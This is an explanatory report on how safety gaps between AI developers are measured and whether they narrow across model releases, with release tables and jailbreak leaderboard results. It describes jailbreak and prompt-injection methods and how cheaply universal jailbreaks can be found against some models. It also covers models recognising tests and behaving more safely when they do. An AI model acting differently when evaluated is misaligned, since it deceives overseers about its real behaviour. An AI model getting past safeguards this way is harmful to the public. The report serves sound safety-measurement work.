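# Whether safety gaps between AI developers narrow over successive model releases

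## What a safety gap between AI developers is

A safety gap between AI developers is the difference in how well their models resist misuse, as measured by the same test. The models are large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and offer as assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Most of these companies add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from helping with harm such as fraud, cyberattacks or building weapons, but some do this much better than others. A leading developer's safeguards test as strong compared with its rivals', and a trailing developer's test as weak. These terms describe safeguards rather than ability, so a company that sells one of the most capable models can still be a trailing developer.

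The gap drew wide attention in early 2025. That January DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model close in ability to the best American ones, and let anyone download it. The first tests of R1 found it slightly to very much less resistant to misuse than its rivals. Six months later xAI, an AI company founded by Elon Musk, released Grok 4 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described such cards as an industry standard. Several other companies, by contrast, added safeguards to their new models that year because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026).

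xAI writes in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that without safeguards, advanced models "could lower the barrier to entry for bad actors". A person who wants help with a crime needs only one sufficiently capable model to cooperate, so strong safeguards at one company protect the public less when a rival's model of similar ability will answer the same request.

Developers replace their models every few months, and each release gives a trailing developer a chance to catch up. The gap should close over a few releases if weak safeguards come from haste or inexperience, but it could last for years if they come from a settled choice or from how a company distributes its models.

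### How a model comes to refuse

A developer trains a model in stages. The first stage uses general text and produces a base model, which can continue almost any piece of writing and has no settled habit of refusing requests. The model learns to refuse later, in post-training, when the developer shows it examples of the desired behavior. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalog page for an xAI model, describes a typical case. xAI post-trained the model on demonstrations of correct refusals under its own safety policy, then added a fixed instruction before every request to remind the model of that policy, along with filters on user inputs.

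Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter checks a request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user, so a filter can catch a harmful answer that the model's own training let through. Account monitoring is slower. The developer reviews its customers' activity over time and can warn or ban those who keep asking for harmful things. xAI says that it monitors public exchanges with Grok on the social network X for this purpose. Since September 2026 it has also let businesses that build products on its models attach an identifier to each of their customers, so that xAI can trace a violation to one person rather than only to the business.

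Safeguards can also make a model refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones (over-refusal), which annoys paying customers. A developer can always make a model refuse more by making it less useful, so in this report, stronger safeguards are those that block more harm without blocking much else.

These layers differ in how long they take to change. A new base model is slow and expensive to build, and Deutscher (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that AI companies often reuse one across several releases. Post-training is quicker. When DeepSeek released the final version of its V4-Flash model in July 2026, it kept the size and architecture of the April preview and redid only the post-training. A company can change a filter or a standing instruction without releasing anything. A trailing developer can therefore improve its safeguards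 before its next generation of models, and a gap that lasts several releases is hard to explain by lead times alone. However, building filters that withstand determined attackers takes research, which a smaller company may not have done.

Refusing misuse is also only one part of safety. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labor market. xAI similarly measures "abuse potential" separately from "concerning propensities" in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), and treats malicious use and loss of control as separate axes in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon may still deceive its user or pursue an aim that nobody gave it, so a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, does not show what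 goals the model has.

### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work on only one question, but a universal jailbreak can be reused for most harmful requests in a field, which makes it far more useful to an attacker.

Jailbreaks matter when comparing developers because plain requests often don't reveal differences between their models. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025), one of the early comparisons, tested R1, a smaller model derived from it, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When asked directly for harmful help, the models refused almost every time. The worst result, Gemini's, was 6% on a harmfulness score that grades how specific and convincing a harmful answer is. The team then tried a dozen jailbreaks. R1 was "somewhat less robust"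 than the others, with a particularly large difference on non-violent crimes such as fraud and cybercrime, though the ranking shifted a good deal from one jailbreak to the next. Finally, the team gave the three American models and the smaller R1 model further training designed to remove their refusals. All four then scored above 80% and refused very little.

So the gap in that study was close to nothing under the mildest test, because nearly everything passed, and close to nothing under the harshest, because everything failed. It showed only in between. The size of a safety gap always depends on how hard the tester pushes, and two studies that push differently can report very different gaps for the same pair of models without either being wrong. (Murphy and colleagues also use the phrase "safety gap" for something else, the difference between one model before and after its developer adds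 safeguards.)

### Served models and open-weight models

When a developer serves a model, the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send it requests. Because every request passes through the developer's computers, the developer can filter and monitor requests, ban users, fix a weakness the day after someone reports it, or withdraw the model.

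An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Of the safeguards above, only refusal training is built into the downloaded model, and further training can remove it. Murphy and colleagues point out that a simple output filter would have protected the American models against the attack they used, and they criticize those companies for not having one. But nobody can impose a filter on a model running on an attacker's own machine, and the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published.

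One model can be available by several routes, with different protection on each. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that DeepSeek published the weights of V4.1-Flash under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, modify and run the model. People can also use it in DeepSeek's app, which includes the company's safety checks. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log*, since 13 November 2026 businesses that use the API have been able to switch on a setting that reviews the model's inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker when it detects a risk. DeepSeek calls this "basic risk control" and tells businesses that serve the public to enable it, but they can leave it off. How easy V4.1-Flash is to misuse therefore depends on whether someone uses the downloaded weights, the app or the API. A fair comparison with a Grok model, which people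 normally use through a service that xAI or a partner runs, has to state which route it covers.

### The releases from January 2025 to December 2026

Of the trailing developers, DeepSeek and xAI have the longest run of releases to track. DeepSeek lists its models' release dates in its change log, and xAI lists them in the *Release Notes* for its API. The xAI notes omit Grok 4.3, which Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to many models, dates to 30 April 2026 on its *Grok 4.3* page.

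| Developer | Model | Release date | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | Open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Upgrade of R1 |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | One model with a reasoning and a direct mode |
| DeepSeek | V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Experimental version on 29 September |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 24 April 2026 (preview) | Final version on 13 August |
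| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | New architecture; update on 17 October |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | No system card at launch |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | Cheaper and quicker than Grok 4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Early builds live from 1 November |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 10 March 2026 (API) | System card dated 7 April |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | Absent from xAI's release notes |
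| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | First release after the purchase of the coding company Cursor |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | New base model; xAI also reports new safeguards |

Based on these dates, xAI released a new model about every two months and DeepSeek about every four. Neither went five months without a release, so both had repeated opportunities to change their safeguards.

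Release dates are less exact than they look in a table. xAI quietly routed a growing share of its users to preliminary builds of Grok 4.1 for two weeks before announcing it. DeepSeek used the API name "deepseek-reasoner" for R1, then for R1-0528, and later for the reasoning modes of V3.1, V3.2 and V4-Flash, so a tester who called that name in two different months may have tested two different models. Old models also sometimes remain available after new ones launch. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said it would send all V4-Pro requests to the new model from 14 September, but it then kept V4-Pro available because users asked for it.

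xAI has also changed its name. It is now a unit of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and it launched Grok 4.5 as SpaceXAI, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In October Musk announced a further change to SpaceXSI, according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), and the company's documentation now uses that name, though its API is still the xAI API.

### Four things that "narrowing" can mean

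Suppose that, under one fixed set of jailbreaks, a leading developer's model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests and a trailing developer's model answers 70. The gap is 50 points. (The numbers are invented.)

Most people who say that the gap is narrowing mean that trailing developers are improving faster than leading ones. For example, suppose the leading developer's model answers 10 harmful requests and the trailing developer's model answers 40, a gap of 30. If the gap was larger a year earlier and both developers have improved since, the trailing one has improved by more.

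The gap would also be 30 if the leading developer's new model answered 40 requests and the trailing developer's still answered 70. In that case the leader has become less safe and the trailing developer has not improved. This can happen without carelessness, for example if a company loosens its model's refusals after many complaints about over-refusal and goes too far. The gap alone cannot distinguish this from real catching up, so each developer's level has to be reported with it.

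Another measure is the safety of the weakest model. If the leader goes from 20 to 5 and the trailing developer from 70 to 55, the gap is still 50 points, but the model an attacker would pick now answers 15 fewer requests in every 100. This may be the change that matters most to anyone concerned with the harm done. The weakest model is hard to track because it can belong to a different company each year and because open-weight models stay in circulation. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is as easy to misuse as it ever was, whatever the company has released since. The safety of the weakest model can still improve if the comparison is limited to models of current ability.

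Narrowing can also refer to time. The capability lag is the number of months until a trailing developer's model can do what a leading developer's model could do, and the safeguard lag is the number of months until its safeguards are as strong as the leading developer's were. DeepSeek put V4-Pro "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro in ability, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its 'Sputnik moment'*. If safeguards take longer than that to follow, the public can for a time get a certain level of ability without the protection that leading developers attached to it. A shorter safeguard lag reduces that time but does not guarantee a smaller gap in points. A developer that is 12 months behind leaders who improve by 10 points a year trails them by 10 points. If it cuts the lag to 8 months while the leaders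 speed up to 30 points a year, it trails them by 20.

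## Measuring the gap and keeping the test the same

Measuring any kind of narrowing requires a safety score for each model at each release. Testers get that score in several ways, and the method they choose can determine whether a gap appears at all.

### Choosing a measure

The easiest measure to run is the refusal rate on plain requests, sent without any jailbreak. It shows what a casual user would get, and it can differ widely between developers. The table gives scores from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford University, for one model from each of six companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) collected these scores in November 2025. A score of 1 is perfect.

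| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

HarmBench is a broad set of harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests is a list of more blatant ones, and XSTest consists largely of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Nearly every model passes the last two, so only HarmBench shows a large gap. Run this way, none of the three tests how models respond to people who do more than ask once. Murphy and colleagues found a gap between R1 and its American rivals only under jailbreaks.

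Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers after the tester applies a stated set of jailbreaks. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to measure it. The test has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, in fields from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment. They ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models and defenses, and no attack or defense was consistently effective. A quarter of the text behaviors are requests for copyrighted material, so a model can do badly on HarmBench without giving much help to anyone dangerous.

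The HarmBench column in the table comes from HELM's version of the test, which differs from the original. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, a catalog page, HELM sends each behavior to the model directly and uses its own grader, whereas the original wraps the behaviors in jailbreaks and uses a different grader. A company's HELM score therefore cannot be compared with an attack success rate "on HarmBench" from elsewhere.

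The other widely used instrument is StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. It has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all forbid, and it grades how useful an answer would be to an attacker. A grading model decides whether the answer was a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it was, each from 1 to 5 and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

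score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

On StrongREJECT, a refusal scores 0, and so does a rambling answer that never gets to the point. This is a better guide to harm than counting refusals, but the score depends on both a model's willingness to help with harmful requests and its ability to do so. If a developer's next model is just as willing to help but gives better answers, its score gets worse even though its safeguards have not changed.

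An attack success rate depends on which jailbreaks the test uses. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten commercial models with 200 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The median success rate was 33.8% for plain requests and 86.0% with the paper's strongest jailbreak. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick looked safer than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on plain requests, answering 17% of them compared with 27%, but with the jailbreak the rates were 86% for Llama and 84% for GPT-4.1.

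*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also covers six other models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 91.6% of the time on standard benchmarks, against 66.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast, a lead of 25 percentage points. Under jailbreaks, the lead was 8 points (54.3% against 46.4%). Someone who quoted the benchmark gap one year and the jailbreak gap the next would report that the gap had shrunk by about two thirds, even though neither model had changed.

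Tests should also include conversations, since a real attacker can respond to a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems*, a Cisco study, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 hosted models with 2,006 single prompts each and then with attacks that adapted over several turns. The attack success rate rose from 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, but fell by 35 points for Amazon's Nova Lite. A ranking based on single prompts is a poor guide to how well the same models resist attacks in conversation.

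A more detailed measure is the chance of a break per attempt. The tester sends each request many times, with or without a jailbreak, and records how often it succeeds. This describes an attacker who keeps trying, and it lets researchers compare studies that allowed different numbers of tries. But it takes far more queries, and it leaves out whatever an attacker learns from failed attempts.

The amount of money or expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak is the measure closest to the problem a serious attacker faces. It covers the whole defense, including filters, and has no upper limit. A leading developer whose model already blocks every published jailbreak can still make a new universal one take ten times as much of either to find, while the success rate of published jailbreaks stays at zero.

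The cost of finding a jailbreak is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the skill of the people hired. One team's search gives a single figure with no estimate of its uncertainty, and if the team finds nothing within its budget, the result is a lower bound. Once somebody publishes the jailbreak, the cost drops to almost nothing for everyone else. For open-weight models, cost may be the wrong thing to measure, because an attacker who retrains the model doesn't need a jailbreak.

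### Points, ratios and repeated attempts

Suppose a trailing developer's model answers 94% of harmful requests under a fixed set of jailbreaks, and a leading developer's model answers 8%. At a later release, the rates fall to 60% and 1%. The difference has shrunk from 86 percentage points to 59, while the ratio has grown from about 12 to 60.

Both statements are true because the difference and the ratio measure different things. The difference is how many more harmful requests the trailing developer's model answers out of every 100. The ratio compares how many requests an attacker has to try, on average, to get one answer from each model. That average rose about eightfold for the leading developer's model, from about 12 requests to 100, but less than twofold for the trailing developer's model, from 1.1 to 1.7.

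The ratio between two developers' results can widen or narrow depending on whether one counts answers or refusals. The leading developer's model used to refuse 15 times as often as the other (92% against 6%) and now refuses 2.5 times as often (99% against 40%), so the ratio of refusals has fallen by five sixths. In the same data, the ratio of answers has grown fivefold. Statisticians sometimes use the odds ratio to avoid this problem, because it shows the same change in the gap whichever outcome is counted. Here it falls from about 180 to about 150, a slight narrowing.

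Ratios are also unstable when the leader's rate is low. If the 1% came from a test with 100 prompts, it represents a single answer, and a second such answer would cut the ratio from 60 to 30. It is safest to publish both rates so readers can make whatever comparison they want.

Repeated attempts complicate this further. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

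1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that every attempt fails. The table applies this to models with break rates of 1% and 5% per attempt.

| Attempts | Break rate 1% | Break rate 5% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 4 |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 53 |
| 500 | 99% | 100% | under 1 |

As the number of tries increases, the measured gap starts small, becomes very large and then vanishes, even though the two models stay the same. A tester who allows one try and a tester who allows 500 would both report that the developers are about equally safe, the first because both models usually resist a single try and the second because both usually fail within 500.

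Published comparisons have made this error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for a rival attack. The study sampled one answer per request for the rival attack and 392 for its own, which it counted as successful if the best answer was. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The same error can occur in comparisons between developers or between releases.

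Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, mostly because requests differ. An average break rate of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, or that half of them have a 2% chance and the other half have none. After 50 attempts, 39% of requests would have gotten through in the first case, as the formula predicts, but only 32% in the second, where the share can never pass 50%.

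*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if every request has the same chance of being answered on each attempt, the share still unanswered falls exponentially as attempts increase. If the chances are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the share falls only in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. With an average chance of 1% and 500 attempts, the even spread would leave about 10% of requests unanswered, compared with less than 1% if every request had the same chance.

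In real tests, too, attack success rises more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. The security firm Gray Swan attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while it works. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Independent attempts at 4.7% would give 38% with ten, which is close to the measured rate, and 99% with 100, which is far above it.

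*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better way to extrapolate success rates to more tries. The method lets the chance of success vary from request to request and estimates the spread from a modest number of tries. When 100 tries per request were used to predict the success rate at 1,000, it was off by 1.7 points on average, compared with 12 for the simple approach. The paper also reports an attack that did worse than another with one try but better by 15 tries, so even a ranking of attacks has to state the number of tries.

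Attackers learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. A developer that monitors accounts may also ban an attacker long before the fiftieth attempt, which a formula based only on the model leaves out. Developers can't ban someone who runs downloaded weights, so assuming many attempts is more realistic for open-weight models than for models the developer hosts.

### Keeping the test the same from one release to the next

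To say that a developer improved between two releases, a tester has to change only the model. The tester keeps the same prompts, grader, attack strength and access, and includes a matching set of harmless requests.

**Prompts.** The requests should be ones a model ought to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 160 "harmful" requests and found some that no provider forbids, such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests in the political activities category, they judged one to be a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly allowed. A model that answers the two allowed requests has not failed, and a developer does not make its next model safer by tuning it to refuse them.

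The test also needs enough prompts. Suppose a model answers 50 out of 50 harmful requests. If its true rate were 94%, it would do this about 4.5% of the time (0.94^50). The usual standard excludes true rates that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 94% to 100%. Likewise, if a leading developer's model answers none of 50, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. As a rough rule, a model that answers none of n harmful requests could have a true rate of up to 3/n, so a claim that it answers less than 1% of them needs about 300 requests with none answered.

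Measuring the gap between two models takes more data than measuring one model's rate, and measuring a change in that gap takes more still. With 50 prompts per model and rates near one half, the margin of error on the gap is about plus or minus 20 points. Checking whether the gap narrowed between two releases involves four measured rates, which raises the margin to about 28 points. Detecting a 10-point narrowing would take nearly 400 prompts per model. Using the same prompts each time helps, because every model then faces the same mix of easy and hard ones.

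Few testers read every answer, so a program usually decides which ones count as harmful. The choice of program can affect the results more than the choice of model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the results in three ways. One attack had a success rate of 96.0% with a grader that only looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a grader that follows StrongREJECT's instructions. The researchers read one model's 50 answers to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request.

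Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers and compared their ratings with those of automated graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overrated harm by 0.48 on average, while the StrongREJECT and HarmBench graders overrated it by about 0.01.

Even a decent grader can create a gap that doesn't exist. The rate it reports is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers it catches) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − true rate)

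Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each answer 50% of harmful requests, and the grader judges 80% of each model's responses correctly. The measured rates are still 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues also note a real case in which graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models.

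Grading errors matter most when a leading developer's true rate is close to zero. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. With the invented rates of 60% and 1% again, it would report about 56% and 6%. The difference shrinks from 59 to about 50 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 60 to under 10. When a model is nearly always safe, most of its reported failures may be grading mistakes, so someone should read them.

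**Attack strength** covers which jailbreaks the tester uses, how many attempts each gets and how long an answer may run. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length limit alone could move success rates by up to 30% with an older kind of grader that searches for phrases, so they fixed the limit at 512 tokens (a few hundred words). Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on one model. Under the original rules, the first attack succeeded 64% of the time and the second 32%. When both had at most five answers to choose from, the first succeeded 16% of the time and the second 66%.

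**Access.** The tester has to access both models the same way, with the same settings. Conley and Chang tested models through their APIs, without the filters or standing instructions that a finished product might add. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on the reasoning mode lowered the success rate of attacks in conversation by 45 points. Testing one release with reasoning off and the next with it on could therefore show a large improvement that came from the setting rather than the new release.

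Safeguards outside the model also affect test results. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through a graphical interface in Anthropic's tests, prompt injections succeeded within 200 attempts 79% of the time without added safeguards and 57% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, none succeeded. DeepSeek's app, API and downloadable weights therefore each need their own test.

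A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on every test described so far. *OR-Bench* compared 32 models and found a strong correlation between blocking harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones, according to *BioTIER* (2026). Tests usually address this by including both kinds of request. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*, which has 450 items, pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that are unsafe.

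In the November 2025 scores, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both got 0.97 on XSTest, but GPT-5 got 0.98 on HarmBench and Grok 4 got 0.40. So at least as measured by XSTest, GPT-5's lead did not come from refusing indiscriminately. If a trailing developer's HarmBench score rises while its XSTest score falls, its model has probably just become more likely to refuse requests in general.

### How a fixed test goes wrong

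A test that never changes has problems of its own, and most of them make the gap look narrower than it is.

A measured safety gap can narrow simply because the test is saturated, meaning that most models score so well that it no longer separates them. SimpleSafetyTests had nearly reached that point by November 2025, with five of the six models scoring 0.97 or above. Stanford AIMS Lab now marks both HELM's version of HarmBench and XSTest as saturated. A leading developer at 0.98 has almost no room to rise, so any progress by a trailing developer narrows the gap on that test, even though the leader may have improved just as much against attacks that the test does not contain.

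Developers can also train on public tests, deliberately or because the prompts turn up in the text they collect. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, at 91.0%, but got 33.8% on the new ones. Memorization doesn't explain all of the drop, since the new prompts were subtler, but the published score alone would have been a very poor guide to performance on the new prompts. Ma and colleagues compared models including Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, using a filter from the same family as Qwen3Guard-8B to grade their tests and a Qwen model to remove easy prompts.

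To keep developers from tuning on the test, Mazeika and colleagues split HarmBench into 100 behaviors for tuning and 410 for testing only. The 410 are public, though, so the rule works only if everyone follows it in good faith.

Private tests solve that problem, but when the developer runs them, outsiders cannot check the prompts or the grader, or whether either changed between releases. A falling answer rate on a company's own test, such as the one xAI reports for its Grok models, is evidence that the company improved on something it chose to measure. It cannot show a gap between developers unless the company runs the same test on its rivals' models. Private tests run by outsiders are better on both counts, and FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis each maintain a tracker that compares developers.

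Jailbreak tests also become outdated, because once an attack is public, developers can train their next models to resist it. Success rates on a fixed set of attacks then fall, even if a new attack would work as well as ever. Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety tests, including resistance to fixed attacks, rise with a model's general ability. Resistance to adaptive attacks was less closely tied to ability. A trailing developer could therefore improve its score on an old jailbreak set just by building a more capable model.

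Testers can update their attacks and still compare results across releases by running the new attacks on the old models as well as the new ones. Price statisticians do something similar when goods disappear from shops, pricing the old and new baskets side by side for one period. Open-weight models can always be retested because their weights remain available, but models offered only through a developer's service have to be tested before the developer withdraws them.

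The hardest problem is that models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a project of LASR Labs and UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model was the best at telling them apart in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. These results are an upper bound on what happens in practice, because the researchers asked the question outright, and a model may not consider it unprompted.

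*Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that on up to 28% of HarmBench items, reasoning models showed unprompted awareness that they were being tested. Bharadwaj summarizes work by the interpretability company Goodfire and UK AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often in their reasoning and that this inflates their measured safety. If so, part of a trailing developer's apparent improvement may come from its models getting better at spotting tests.

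It is unclear how much of a model's safety score depends on its noticing that it is being tested. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, located the neurons (individual units inside the network) that were most active when a model wrote that it was being tested. Suppressing 5,000 of them nearly eliminated such remarks and, in Alibaba's QwQ-32B, also reduced refusals. This does not prove that the model had refused because it noticed the test, since the remarks themselves accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop, and about half of it occurred because the same neurons feed directly into refusal. Counting how often a model writes "this is a test" is therefore a weak way to correct its score.

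The effect also differs between developers, which is the worst case for a comparison. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* describes an experiment in which a one-sentence standing instruction told the model that safety researchers would review its answer. Claude Opus 4.7 became 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely, which moved the gap between them by 56 points.

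Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* that, across 37 open-weight models, presenting a request as hypothetical lowered outright refusals by about 6 points and in some cases raised compliance on HarmBench by as much as 30 points. They concluded that no single awareness score reliably predicts how safely a model behaves in use. For now, testers can write prompts that resemble real traffic, avoid any mention of evaluation, and publish how easily each model recognizes the test, as Li and colleagues recommend.

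### A checklist

Before accepting that a safety gap has narrowed or widened, check the following:

1. **Rates:** the source gives both developers' rates at both dates, as well as the gap.
2. **Measure:** it is the same at both dates, and the scores are not all bunched near 0% or 100%.
3. **Prompts:** they are the same ones, clearly harmful, and numerous enough for the size of the change.
4. **Grader:** it is the same one, and someone has checked its mistakes separately for each model.
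5. **Attacks:** the jailbreaks and the number of attempts match, and newer attacks have also been run on the older models.
6. **Access:** the route, the settings and the exact model version match.
7. **Over-refusal:** the model does not refuse more harmless requests than before.
8. **Independence:** someone other than the developer ran the test, on prompts that the developer had not seen.
9. **Test recognition:** the prompts do not announce a test, or the source reports how often each model noticed.

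## How wide the gap was in late 2026

In the second half of 2026, the gap between developers was widest under ready-made jailbreaks. Hundreds of them worked reliably against the flagship models of xAI and Google, and none did against those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Measured by the chance that a single attempt succeeds, Google's newest model was only a few percentage points behind OpenAI's. US government investigators got past the safeguards of all four companies' products in less than 12 hours each.

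Each group of testers built its own procedure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research center GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Company-wide grades don't provide one. The Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first in summer 2026, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026), but its grades also cover matters such as transparency and governance.

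### The cost of a reusable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers tested the newest flagship model from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They used the developers' own APIs, so the test covered any filters the companies run there as well as the models' own refusals.

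The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half explicitly state a harmful purpose. The team gathered 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published research and public forums, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built the other 500 by hand. None of the jailbreaks adapts to the model's responses.

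Sending every jailbreak with every request to all four models would have taken more than two million queries, so FAR.AI screened the jailbreaks in three rounds. In each field, a jailbreak first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it passed the last round in at least one field.

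| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of those found by random search. The expert's jailbreaks worked best in the same fields as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited the same weak points more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

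The difference between the companies predated July. Testers also found no universal jailbreaks in two slightly older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tested xAI's Grok 4.3 two weeks before Grok 4.5 and found ten expert-made universal jailbreaks in biology, compared with none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. xAI has since released Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7, so the $58 figure is for a model two releases old.

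Without a jailbreak, the models looked much more alike, as Murphy and colleagues had found for earlier models. Every model declined almost all requests even in chemistry and explosives, the two fields where the experts disagreed most about how harmful the requests were.

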